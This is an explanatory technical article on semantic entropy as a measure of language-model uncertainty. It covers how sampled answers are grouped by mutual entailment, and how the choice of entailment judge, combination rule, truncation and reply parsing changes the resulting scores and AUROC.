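# Grouping sampled answers by mutual entailment, and how the result depends on the entailment judge

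## From sampled answers to an uncertainty score

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about its answer to a question. Computing it involves asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. With ten answers, the entropy is zero if they all name Paris, however they word it, and highest if each names a different city. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure as a way to tell when a model's answer can be trusted. A second model, the entailment judge, usually groups the answers by deciding whether one answer in a pair follows from the other, and any mistake it makes can affect the score.

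### Asking the same question several times

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A single answer is therefore only one sample, and it reveals little about what else the model might have written. A wrong answer can also read as fluently as a right one.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal variation in its answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Asked for the drug's target with identical instructions each time, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. They call claims confabulations when they are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary here means that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer,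 so resampling is well suited to detecting these errors.

This only works if the answers are sampled randomly. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer every time, so the entropy is zero however uncertain the model is. The amount of randomness is tuned through the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token distribution. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, then marked a separate answer, generated by the same model at 0.1, as right or wrong.

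Reading that spread as uncertainty assumes that the frequency with which a model generates an answer equals its credence in that answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call this assumption sampling faithfulness in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, and note that work in this area usually makes it without stating it. Even where the assumption holds, a low spread means only that the model is confident in an answer, which may be a misconception it learned in training.

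### Why different strings are the wrong thing to count

Entropy is the standard measure of spread. For outcomes with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally probable. The figures below use natural logarithms.

The obvious outcomes to count are the answers themselves, as strings. Kuhn and colleagues show what goes wrong with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Over the three strings the entropy is

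−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94.

A model that gave "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same three probabilities would also score 0.94, although that model is torn between cities and the first one is mostly torn between phrasings. Once the two Paris strings count as one meaning, with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, the first model's entropy falls to

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

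and the second model's stays at 0.94. Nearly two thirds of the first model's apparent uncertainty came from wording. The problem grows with the length of the answers, since a full sentence has many more paraphrases than a place name.

### Entailment and groups

Counting meanings requires a test for whether two texts mean the same thing, and the usual test is based on entailment. Text A entails text B if a reader can infer B from A. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling an ordered pair of texts (A, B) as entailment if B follows from A, contradiction if B cannot be true when A is, and neutral otherwise.

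Entailment depends on the order of the pair. "Paris, on the Seine, is the capital of France" entails "Paris is the capital of France", but the reverse pair is neutral because the shorter sentence doesn't mention the river. "Rome is the capital of France" contradicts both. Researchers usually group two answers when each entails the other, though they also use a more lenient version of this rule.

A group, also called a cluster or a semantic class, is a set of sampled answers that the method treats as having one meaning. The entropy formula uses the groups as outcomes, so every answer must belong to exactly one. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, this requires the relation "means the same as" to be all or nothing, to hold in both directions, and to carry over, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. True sameness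 of meaning has these properties, but a judge's verdicts on separate pairs may lack the last one. In practice, a greedy procedure still turns the verdicts into groups, taking the answers one at a time.

### Two formulas for semantic entropy

The original formula uses the probabilities that the answering model assigns to its own text. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability of a group c is the sum over the answers in it:

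p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all s in c.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution over groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x).

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so in practice the sum covers only the groups that appear in the sample. Farquhar and colleagues divide each group's probability by the total over the observed groups so that the values add up to one. They also need this step because they use the average log-probability per token, and the raw group totals could then exceed one. They use the average to offset the low probability that a long answer gets from multiplying many token probabilities together.

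Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues propose a discrete version that replaces p(c | x) with the share of sampled answers in group c. If seven of ten answers are in one group and three in another, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and H = −Σ p log p is 0.61. In their experiments, the discrete version performed about as well as the original.

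With the usual ten samples, however, this estimate underestimates the entropy on average. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* by comparing it with a reference value computed from 100 samples with token probabilities. Ten samples miss some of the rarer meanings, which then add nothing to the sum, and this error would remain even with a perfect entailment judge.

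### What AUROC measures and what it ignores

An uncertainty score is useful if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual yardstick is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As McCabe and colleagues put it, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. One can compute it by taking every pair of a wrong and a right answer and counting how often the wrong one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. (The sentence that defines AUROC in *Semantic Uncertainty* has "correct" and "incorrect" the wrong way round, but the results there follow the usual reading.)

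Grouping answers improves AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found that ten answers from their largest model formed an average of 3.89 groups for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. The number of groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. The method also doesn't need many samples. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.791 with three samples per question, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten.

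AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves every comparison between a wrong and a right answer, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a proof. Examples include doubling every entropy, taking its square root, or dividing it by the logarithm of the number of samples, as Pishehvar and colleagues do to bring it between 0 and 1. Rescaling can change measures that depend on the scores' values. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a logarithmic scoring rule varied over a range of 5.7 nats (units of natural-log entropy) across five rescalings of one set of probabilities that preserved their ranking, while AUROC stayed the same.

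AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, not their scale. This is often an advantage, because an entropy is not a probability of error and should not be scored as one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this reason for choosing AUROC over calibration, which measures whether answers held with confidence p are right about a fraction p of the time. But ignoring scale can also hide a faulty judge. If a judge inflated every entropy without changing the order, AUROC would stay the same, but a user who had set a fixed threshold for rejecting answers would reject far too many.

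Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so the discrete score takes at most 42 values and many questions tie. A judge that gives more questions the same score leaves fewer comparisons for AUROC to count.

We cannot tell from a good AUROC where the ordering comes from. On a synthetic arithmetic benchmark, Pishehvar and colleagues got 0.830 and 0.867 from semantic entropy in two runs, and 0.839 and 0.830 from question difficulty alone, measured by the number of digits and operations. The ordering also fails where models are confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Wrong answers there had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones, but the difference was too small to be of much use. No improvement in the judge would remove this limit, because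 it applies to the whole approach.

### Wrong splits and wrong merges

A judge's errors can split answers with the same meaning into different groups or merge answers with different meanings into one.

Splits raise the entropy. If a group of probability p breaks into parts a and b, the entropy goes up by

−a log(a/p) − b log(b/p)

which is always positive. A merge is the same step in reverse, so it lowers the entropy by the same expression. Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia include seven that mean Canberra and three that mean Sydney. The discrete formula gives:

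| What the judge does | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups the answers correctly | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| Splits the Canberra answers | 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 |
| Merges the two cities | 10 | 0 |
| Puts one Canberra answer with Sydney | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| Puts one Sydney answer with Canberra | 8, 2 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the judge makes both errors, removing an answer from its own group and adding it to another, so the entropy can move either way. The direction also depends on the estimator. The formula printed in *Semantic Uncertainty* is an unweighted average of −log p over the observed groups rather than the weighted sum, and with it a merge can raise the score. For example, groups with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 score 2.00, and merging the first two raises the score to 2.31. The simple rule about direction holds for the two formulas given above.

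Both errors occur in practice. Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia and got several answers that correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. The short answers did not entail these details, so the answers fell into separate groups and the entropy was near its maximum, even though almost all the answers agreed on the city. The judge labelled those pairs correctly, but the split was wrong for this question, which asked only for the city. Farquhar and colleagues describe a milder case, in which "1998" and "1 October 1998" landed in different groups as answers to when a television service began, making the model look uncertain.

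Wrongly merging answers can be just as damaging. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports that when the samples were computer programs, an NLI judge put all of them into a single group for over 80% of the Python and SQL prompts. Those prompts all have an entropy of zero, which leaves the AUROC close to chance. Wrong merges are less common on ordinary short answers, but not negligible. *Anchor and Check* (2026), a study of checking one model's answer against others, audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly wrong.

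All five rows of the table describe the same ten answers, so the differences in entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1.09, come only from the judge. A judge that rejected every pair would have given an entropy of 2.30. A judge that understands paraphrase does not always improve on a cruder method. When *Anchor and Check* replaced exact string matching with a small NLI model on two question-answering datasets, the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. A reported semantic entropy therefore depends on both the answering model and the judge, though papers usually attribute it to the answering model alone.

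## Mutual entailment as the test of same meaning

It is hard to test directly whether two answers mean the same thing. Entailment replaces that problem with a pair of inferences, which existing NLI classifiers can already check. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to linguistics, citing work by Peter Culicover from 1968, and they adopt it as a definition: two sequences mean the same thing if and only if they entail each other. Written out, the argument is:

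1. Two texts mean the same if and only if a reader can infer each from the other.
2. The judge's label "entailment" shows correctly when a reader can infer one text from another.
3. So two answers mean the same exactly when the judge labels both directions "entailment".

Merging two answers because each can be inferred from the other relies on the "if" in this definition, and separating them because one cannot be inferred from the other relies on the "only if". The definition in Farquhar and colleagues includes only the "only if", and they acknowledge that mutual entailment does not always guarantee the same meaning. Their procedure still merges any two answers that entail each other, so it relies on the "if" as well.

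### Where inference and sameness come apart

In formal logic, A entails B if B is true in every possible situation where A is true. A false arithmetic statement is true in no situation, so by this definition it entails everything. If the question is "What is 17 × 24?", the correct answer is 408, but the wrong answers 398 and 418 would entail each other and share a group. This would hide the disagreement that semantic entropy should measure.

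The test therefore needs inference in the everyday sense of what a reader would conclude from a text. But readers use background knowledge, and the definition doesn't limit how much. Asked who wrote *Macbeth*, a model might answer "Shakespeare" or "the author of *Hamlet*". These answers should be merged because they refer to the same man, but a reader can infer each from the other only if they know who wrote *Hamlet*.

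The "only if" half fails more often, because people readily treat two texts as equivalent when one of them says a little more. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues examined the phrase pairs in PPDB, a paraphrase database that until then had counted its pairs only as approximately equivalent. Some pairs were one-way entailments, such as "little girl" and "girl", and others excluded each other, such as "nobody" and "someone". Requiring entailment in both directions would reject both kinds. That is clearly right for "nobody" and "someone", but "a girl" and "a little girl" are hardly different answers to the question of who let the dog out.

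What the judge detects as inference also depends on its training data. According to *Reverse-engineering NLI* (2026), the three labels go back at least to FraCaS, a 1996 test suite, and researchers now commonly use the SNLI corpus and derivatives such as MNLI as a proxy for the task. The people who built these datasets wrote sentences that were true, false or undetermined given a premise. A classifier trained on them learns what people accept as following from a description. This standard is close to the everyday sense of inference but looser than proof, and most of the training pairs are not answers to questions.

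### Why the comparison includes the question

Entailment holds between claims, and a short answer often isn't a claim. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, "Paris." on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris.", because a bare name asserts nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it asserts that Paris is the capital, so the two answers entail each other. A judge given only the answers has no basis for inferring the long one from the short one.

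The question also determines what a short answer refers to. "Edison" is a complete answer to "Who invented the phonograph?" because readers take it to mean Thomas Edison. It does not answer "Which member of the Edison family became governor of New Jersey?", where the correct answer is Thomas's son Charles.

Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer, join the two texts with a special separator token, and have a DeBERTa classifier label the combined text. They then swap the order and repeat. Farquhar and colleagues do much the same with DeBERTa. For a prompted judge, they state the question, list the two answers, and ask whether the first semantically entails the second. They also tell the answering model to reply in "a single brief but complete sentence", so that most answers make a claim even without the question.

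Adding the question completes a fragmentary answer but doesn't remove extra information, so "Paris" still doesn't entail "Paris, which lies on the Seine".

### Four rules for combining the two directions

For answers A and B, the judge labels the pair once from A to B and once from B to A. Three possible labels in each direction give nine combinations, and a rule must specify which of them count as equivalence.

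- The strict rule requires entailment in both directions, so it accepts one combination of the nine.
- The lenient rule requires entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither. It accepts three combinations.
- The one-direction rule requires only that A entails B. It also accepts three combinations, because the label from B to A can be anything.
- The larger-probability rule uses probabilities instead of labels. If p(A → B) is the probability that the judge gives to entailment from A to B, the score is max(p(A → B), p(B → A)), and the answers are equivalent if the score exceeds a threshold.

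Kuhn and colleagues use the strict rule, which McCabe and colleagues call "strict entailment". Farquhar and colleagues describe two rules in their methods section. For question answering and mathematics, they use GPT-3.5 as the judge and require entailment in both directions. For biographies, they take a factual claim written by GPT-4, generate questions that the claim might answer, and compare the claim with new short answers to those questions. There they use DeBERTa and the lenient rule, which they call a "non-defeating" check. They say they use the lenient rule because DeBERTa has slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning it misses more true entailments.

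Lower recall favours a lenient rule, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of true entailments, labels the rest neutral, and errs independently in the two directions. The strict rule would then accept 0.9² = 81% of true paraphrases, and the lenient rule 1 − 0.1² = 99%. Suppose also that when answers differ in meaning, the judge wrongly finds entailment 5% of the time in each direction and otherwise returns neutral. The strict rule would wrongly merge 0.05² = 0.25% of these pairs, and the lenient rule 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Real errors in the two directions are probably correlated, since both directions contain the same words, and this would narrow both gaps.

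The larger-probability rule comes from Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, who describe it as a quantitative version of "entailment in either direction". Their threshold is not a fixed number. They average the score over all members of a group, and a new answer joins the group with the highest average unless the score for starting a new group is higher. That score is

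α / (α + number of existing groups)

with α set to 0.5. The threshold is therefore 1/3 when there is one group, 1/5 when there are two and 1/7 when there are three. (They pass the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities, but this does not change which is largest.) These thresholds are low. If the first group contains a single answer, and the judge gives the next answer a probability of 0.35 for entailment and 0.60 for contradiction in both directions, the two answers end up together.

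Checking entailment in only one direction makes sense when the two texts have different roles. For example, in one of Kaur and colleagues' methods for marking answers, DeBERTa checks whether a response entails the correct answer. Two sampled answers have the same role, so the result of a one-direction check depends on which comes first. Averaging the two directions removes this dependence on order. McCabe and colleagues describe a method by Lin and colleagues that uses the average entailment probability as a graded measure of similarity, so a pair with clear entailment in only one direction scores about 0.5.

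### The rules applied to four pairs

The pairs below are made-up examples, with the labels an ideal judge would give if it were shown the question. The questions are when people first landed on the Moon, who invented the phonograph and, for the last two pairs, what the capital of France is. The larger-probability column assumes the judge gives each label a probability of 1.

| A | B | A to B | B to A | Strict | Lenient | A to B only | B to A only | Larger probability |
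|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | July 1969 | neutral | entailment | different | same | different | same | same |
| Edison | Thomas Edison | entailment | entailment | same | same | same | same | same |
| Paris | Lyon | contradiction | contradiction | different | different | different | different | different |
| Paris | Paris, which lies on the Seine | neutral | entailment | different | same | different | same | same |

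The labels for Edison assume a reader who knows whom the surname refers to. Kuhn and colleagues give the same pair as an example of one answer in two phrasings, with a semantic entropy of only 0.10. A more literal judge would label A to B neutral because "Edison" does not give a first name, and the strict rule would then split the pair. The labels for the last row assume a reader who does not supply the river from general knowledge. So the labels assume that readers use what they know to identify a person but not to add a fact. This convention is reasonable, but a judge may follow a different one.

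The lenient and larger-probability columns agree in every row. With an ideal judge, they would always agree for claims that could be true. If A entails B and A could be true, then both could be true together, so B cannot contradict A. A judge that finds entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other has therefore probably made a mistake. The lenient rule rejects such pairs, but the larger-probability rule can accept them.

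"1969" and "July 1969" receive the same two labels as the pair in which only one answer mentions the Seine, so no rule based on these labels can distinguish the two pairs. Someone might want to distinguish them, because "1969" is incomplete if the question asks for the month and year of the landing, while the river is irrelevant to any question about which city is the capital.

### Whether extra detail makes a different answer

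Kaur and colleagues argue that extra detail should not separate two answers that agree on the fact asked about. In their example, one response to the question about the capital of France is "Paris", and another adds that the city is iconic and romantic and has more than 2,000 years of history. The long response entails the short one, but the short one does not entail the long one, so the strict rule splits them even though both give the same answer. The objection applies to entailment in general, because one answer can entail another without being entailed by it, even when both agree on the fact asked about.

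A defender of mutual entailment can argue that the judge should compare the two texts only as answers to the question, so that each entails the other despite the extra clause about the history of Paris. This describes well what the test should measure, but it requires the judge to disregard irrelevant detail, which goes beyond labelling entailment. Including the question with the answers isn't enough, because by the ordinary definition the extra clause must still follow from the shorter answer. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups even though their method gave the judge the question. They consider the difference between year and date probably irrelevant in that case, and conclude that grouping takes context and judgement.

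Accepting entailment in one direction solves the problem with Paris but creates another, even with a perfect judge. "July 1969" and "May 1969" contradict each other, but both entail "1969", so the lenient rule treats each as equivalent to "1969". A vague answer can therefore link two specific answers that disagree. Under the strict rule, a perfect judge would keep all three apart, because true mutual entailment is transitive.

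Kaur and colleagues compare each new answer with every member of a group, partly to keep unrelated answers out, but incompatible answers can still end up in the same group. Suppose the answers arrive in the order "1969", "July 1969", "May 1969". The second joins the first with a score of 1. The third scores 1 against "1969" and 0 against "July 1969". Its average of 0.5 is above the threshold of 1/3, so it joins the same group, and the discrete entropy is zero.

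Their experiments do not show how much the rule contributes. They used 20 responses per question, marked correctness with GPT-4, and reported the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which summarises how accurate the remaining answers are as the most uncertain ones are rejected. Averaged over two models, and with length normalisation in both cases, their method scored 85.21 against 84.56 for the original semantic entropy on the conversational dataset CoQA, and 85.29 against 84.67 on TriviaQA. These gains are small, and the method changes the rule, the averaging and the condition for starting a new group all at once.

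Extra detail can also be a reason to separate answers, because the detail may be false. "Paris, which lies on the Rhône" names the right city but the wrong river. The strict rule separates this answer from "Paris", which suits someone who wants to know how uncertain the model is about everything it wrote. The lenient rule groups the two answers together, which is usually closer to measuring uncertainty about the fact the question asked for. Most question-answering benchmarks also grade only that fact.

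The choice matters less if the answers contain little beyond what the question asked for. For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues request answers in as few words as possible, such as only a name, place or thing. Another option is to skip entailment and ask a model directly whether two answers mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues already do this when marking answers, using a yes-or-no prompt that asks GPT-4 whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one "within the context of the question". The same prompt could compare two sampled answers, directly testing for the shared meaning that grouping requires. But the judge would then decide which details matter, without a definition of entailment to check its verdicts against.

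## The entailment judge: NLI classifiers and prompted language models

An entailment judge takes two answers in a fixed order and returns a label for the pair. Some judges are NLI classifiers, fairly small models fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs, and these give each label a probability. Others are general language models that receive a written instruction and reply in text. With either kind, a program has to build the input and interpret the output, and small choices in those steps can change which answers share a group.

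### What the classifier receives

Papers on semantic entropy mostly use versions of DeBERTa. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to choose which questions a model should learn to decline. Like Kuhn and colleagues, they give the classifier a premise followed by a hypothesis, with a special token between them. Each contains the question and one answer. For the question about France, the premise might be "What is the capital of France? Paris." and the hypothesis "What is the capital of France? The capital of France is Paris."

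Researchers also have to decide how much of the prompt to give the judge as the question. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, sampled answers with a prompt that began by asking for one brief but complete sentence. It removed that instruction before passing the question and answer to a DeBERTaV3 classifier, because the instruction would have appeared in both halves of the classifier's input and has no bearing on whether the answers agree.

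The classifier reads the two answers together. *BEACON*, a study of hallucination detection (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), calls this design a cross-encoder. It lets the model relate each word of one answer to each word of the other, but the program cannot process an answer once and reuse the result, so it must run the model separately for every ordered pair.

### What the classifier learned from MNLI

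The model deberta-large-mnli was fine-tuned on MNLI, a set of human-written sentence pairs. The input to an entailment judge looks rather different, since both halves begin with the same question and often differ by only a few words.

Neutral is the least reliable of the three labels. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites 2023 research that found annotators agree much less on neutral pairs than on entailments and contradictions. According to the same research, models trained on neutral examples learn spurious correlations more easily because the category is less coherent. This matters for grouping because many of the difficult pairs, in which one answer says slightly more than the other, lie on the border between entailment and neutral.

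### From three probabilities to a verdict

For each pair, the classifier computes a raw score z for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(label) = exp(z of that label) / Σ exp(z), with the sum over all three labels.

The simplest way to get a verdict is to take the most probable label, as Tjandra and colleagues do. Pishehvar and colleagues instead group two answers only if deberta-large-mnli gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions. Bera and colleagues require at least 0.5 in both directions from a DeBERTa-v3-base classifier.

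The threshold is the stricter of these methods. A label with a probability above 0.5 is always the most probable, but with three labels the most probable one can have a probability just above a third. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.45 to entailment, 0.40 to neutral and 0.15 to contradiction from A to B, and 0.70 to entailment from B to A. The strict rule merges the answers if it uses the most probable labels, but separates them if it requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in each direction.

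Some differently stated thresholds are equivalent. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, tested a classifier for deciding whether a passage supports an answer. They accepted the answer if the entailment probability was higher than the sum of the neutral and contradiction probabilities. Since the three add up to one, this is the same as requiring an entailment probability above 0.5.

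Averaging the scores for the two directions can change the result. In the example above the average is 0.575, so a method that applies a threshold of 0.5 to the average would merge the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) computed this average for 1,000 pairs of correct answers, matching the shortest answer to each question with the longest. One pair consisted of "Charles Darwin." and a sentence that also gave the publication date of *The Origin of Species*. The mean score was 0.291. If the classifier had given every pair a score of 1 from long to short and 0 from short to long, the mean would have been 0.5. It must therefore have missed many of the entailments from long to short.

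A threshold on the entailment probability also limits which rules a researcher can use, because it doesn't distinguish neutral from contradiction. The lenient rule treats those two labels differently, so it needs all three probabilities or a separate threshold for contradiction.

### Long answers and truncation

Programs often limit the length of the classifier's input and cut whatever does not fit. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) studied questions that leave out information needed to answer them. In some runs, they limited the two texts together to 100 tokens, including special tokens. They used longest-first truncation, which removes tokens from whichever text is currently longer until the pair fits.

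DeBERTa normally adds three special tokens to a pair, which leaves 97 for the two texts, or about 48 each if both are long. Short factual answers fit, but paragraphs do not. If two paragraphs open with the same 50 tokens and disagree later, the classifier receives two identical texts and will probably predict entailment in both directions. The method then wrongly groups the paragraphs together, even if the classifier would have labelled the full texts correctly.

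Including the question leaves less room for the answers, because the question appears in both halves of the input. With a cap of 100 tokens, a 30-token question would leave about 18 tokens for each answer. Truncation usually removes text from the end, so when the question comes first, the answers lose text and both copies of the question remain.

### How the prompts differ

A prompted judge has no fixed set of labels, so the prompt has to define the comparison, specify the kind of reply, and set how much detail matters.

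Tjandra and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a second judge, because Farquhar and colleagues had found that general language models can judge entailment well. Their prompt gives the question and two possible answers, asks whether the first semantically entails the second, and requests one word: entailment, contradiction or neutral. One of the prompt's worked examples asks which wife of Henry VIII had married twice before becoming queen and married again after his death. Both answers name Anne Boleyn, in different words. The correct answer is Catherine Parr, but the example is labeled entailment, which shows the judge that it should compare the answers with each other without grading their correctness.

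Ilia and Aziz used a shorter prompt with Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, giving it two strings and asking it to answer "True" if the first semantically entails the second and "False" otherwise. The task was to predict the next word of a passage, so the prompt contained no question and the texts broke off mid-sentence. They avoided NLI classifiers for this task because those models are trained on complete sentences. For their question-answering datasets, they used a DeBERTa classifier.

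Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, looked for cases where one vision-language model describes an image very differently from other models. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge and prompted it to answer yes or no to whether the core claim of response A covers the core claim of response B, ignoring differences in wording or level of detail. The prompt states that both responses answer the same question but does not include the question.

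*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rewriting answers so that their wording conveys an appropriate degree of confidence. The method groups sampled answers by giving a language model the question and the complete list of answers, and asking it for a group number for each answer.

| Prompt | Texts per call | Question included | Reply | Instruction about detail or wording |
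|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjandra and colleagues | two | yes | entailment, contradiction or neutral | none, but worked examples |
| Ilia and Aziz | two | no | True or False | none |
| Liao and colleagues | two | no | Yes or No | ignore detail, compare core claims |
| Yeh and colleagues | all | yes | a list of group numbers | ignore hedges |

These prompts can lead to different groups even if the judge follows each one perfectly. Another worked example in the prompt by Tjandra and colleagues asks whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. The label is neutral from "a pie-man" to "a pie-man, a horse, a cow, and a fox". The animals are further answers to the question, so the example does not show how to treat an irrelevant detail, such as the river in "Paris, which lies on the Seine". By the ordinary definition of entailment, the label from "Paris" to that longer answer would also be neutral.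 Liao and colleagues tell the judge to ignore such details, so with their prompt the two answers should end up in the same group.

When the judge ignores detail, the two directions of entailment differ little, because it should reply yes both ways whenever two answers share a core claim. The prompt still uses the word "entails", but it effectively tests whether the answers make the same main point. Without the question, the judge has to guess which point is the main one. In "Paris, the capital of France, has two million inhabitants", the core claim could be the capital's name or its population, depending on what the user asked.

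A judge's accuracy can also depend heavily on how the prompt asks for the verdict, including which replies it permits. Ilia and Aziz had the same Mistral-7B model judge whether a passage entailed an answer, once with a True or False prompt and once with the three labels. They sampled answers to 50 questions from four models and labeled them by hand. Measured against those hand labels, the judge's accuracy ranged from 68% to 73% with True or False and from 56% to 63% with three labels. Checking an answer against a passage is a different task from comparing two answers, so these results do not establish which format is better for grouping.

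### Grouping a whole list in one call

Yeh and colleagues prompt the model to return JSON with one integer for each answer, in the original order. They instruct it to give answers with the same meaning the same integer and to ignore hedges like "I guess". In the prompt's example, two responses name Paris, one of them beginning "I guess", and a third names Berlin, so the correct output is 0, 0, 1.

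A complete list of integers always gives valid groups because it assigns each answer exactly one number. Separate verdicts on pairs can contradict one another, so they may not give valid groups. The prompt defines equivalence as bidirectional entailment, but the model does not report a verdict for any pair, so nobody can tell from the output whether it tested entailment.

Pairwise verdicts are also easier to reuse. A researcher who has stored a three-way label for each direction of every pair can apply the strict rule, the lenient rule or a one-direction rule without running the judge again. A list of group numbers records only the final result, so testing another rule requires changing the prompt and repeating the call, and the new wording may affect more than the rule.

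### Turning a reply into a verdict

A classifier always returns three probabilities, but a language model replies in free text. It may add an explanation, use a different word from the one requested, or refuse to answer. The program therefore needs a rule for extracting the judgment from the reply, and another for replies it cannot parse.

Ilia and Aziz give such a rule for the prompts used to judge whether an answer is plausible. The program converts the reply to lower case and searches it for the strings "true" and "false". If only one appears, that string is the verdict. If neither or both appear, the program leaves that answer out of the calculation. This search is simple but can misread replies. "That is not true" would count as true, and with a yes-or-no prompt, a search for "no" would also match "cannot" and "know".

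Leaving out unreadable replies works for Ilia and Aziz because their score is the share of answers that the judge rates as plausible, which can be computed from the remaining replies. Grouping is harder because every answer must be assigned to a group. Counting an unreadable reply as a no may split a group, and counting it as a yes may merge two. Of the ten answers about Australia's capital, seven name Canberra and three name Sydney, so the correct entropy is 0.61. Counting one unreadable reply as a no can put a Canberra answer in its own group, which changes the group sizes to 6, 3 and 1 and raises the entropy to 0.90. Counting one as a yes can put a Sydney answer in the Canberra group, which lowers the entropy to 0.50.

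The program could also ask again, but at temperature 0 the model will usually repeat the same reply. If token probabilities are available, the program could use those instead of interpreting the text. For one of their comparison methods, Ilia and Aziz offered a model two choices, marked (A) and (B), and compared the probabilities it gave to the markers. With the same approach, a yes-or-no judge would work somewhat like a classifier, producing a probability that the researcher can compare with a threshold.

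When a single call groups the whole list, a bad reply affects every answer to the question. If the model returns nine numbers for ten answers, there is no way to tell which answer is missing. The program should at least check that the reply is valid JSON with the right number of integers.

### How many verdicts ten answers need

A set of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has two directions of entailment to judge. Ten answers therefore require at most 90 verdicts on 45 pairs, and 20 answers require at most 380 verdicts on 190 pairs.

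The greedy procedure usually needs fewer. It keeps one representative for each group and compares a new answer with the representatives, starting with the oldest group, until it finds a match. If all ten answers match the first, nine comparisons are enough, which means 18 verdicts. More generally, if the judge is consistent and the groups have sizes n₁, n₂, …, nₘ in the order in which they start, the number of comparisons is

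1·n₁ + 2·n₂ + … + m·nₘ − m.

Each answer in the second group needs two comparisons, except the one that started the group, which needs one. Seven Canberra answers and three Sydney answers therefore need 11 comparisons (22 verdicts) if a Canberra answer is first, and 15 comparisons (30 verdicts) if a Sydney answer is first.

Under the strict rule, the program can also skip checking the second direction whenever the first is not entailment. Ten answers with ten different meanings would then need as few as 45 verdicts instead of 90. Removing exact duplicates before grouping reduces the number of verdicts further and ensures that identical answers share a group.

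These savings matter more when researchers pool answers from several models. Vashurin and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model for each of five clarified versions of a question, so an ensemble of five models could produce up to 250 distinct answers. Testing every pair would take 62,250 verdicts per question. They compare each answer only with group representatives, which takes 498 verdicts if all the answers match the first. Liao and colleagues test every pair. They pool ten responses from each of six models for each combination of image and prompt, which gives 1,770 pairs and 3,540 verdicts. Their full audit covers 1,900 combinations and needs about 6.7 million verdicts.

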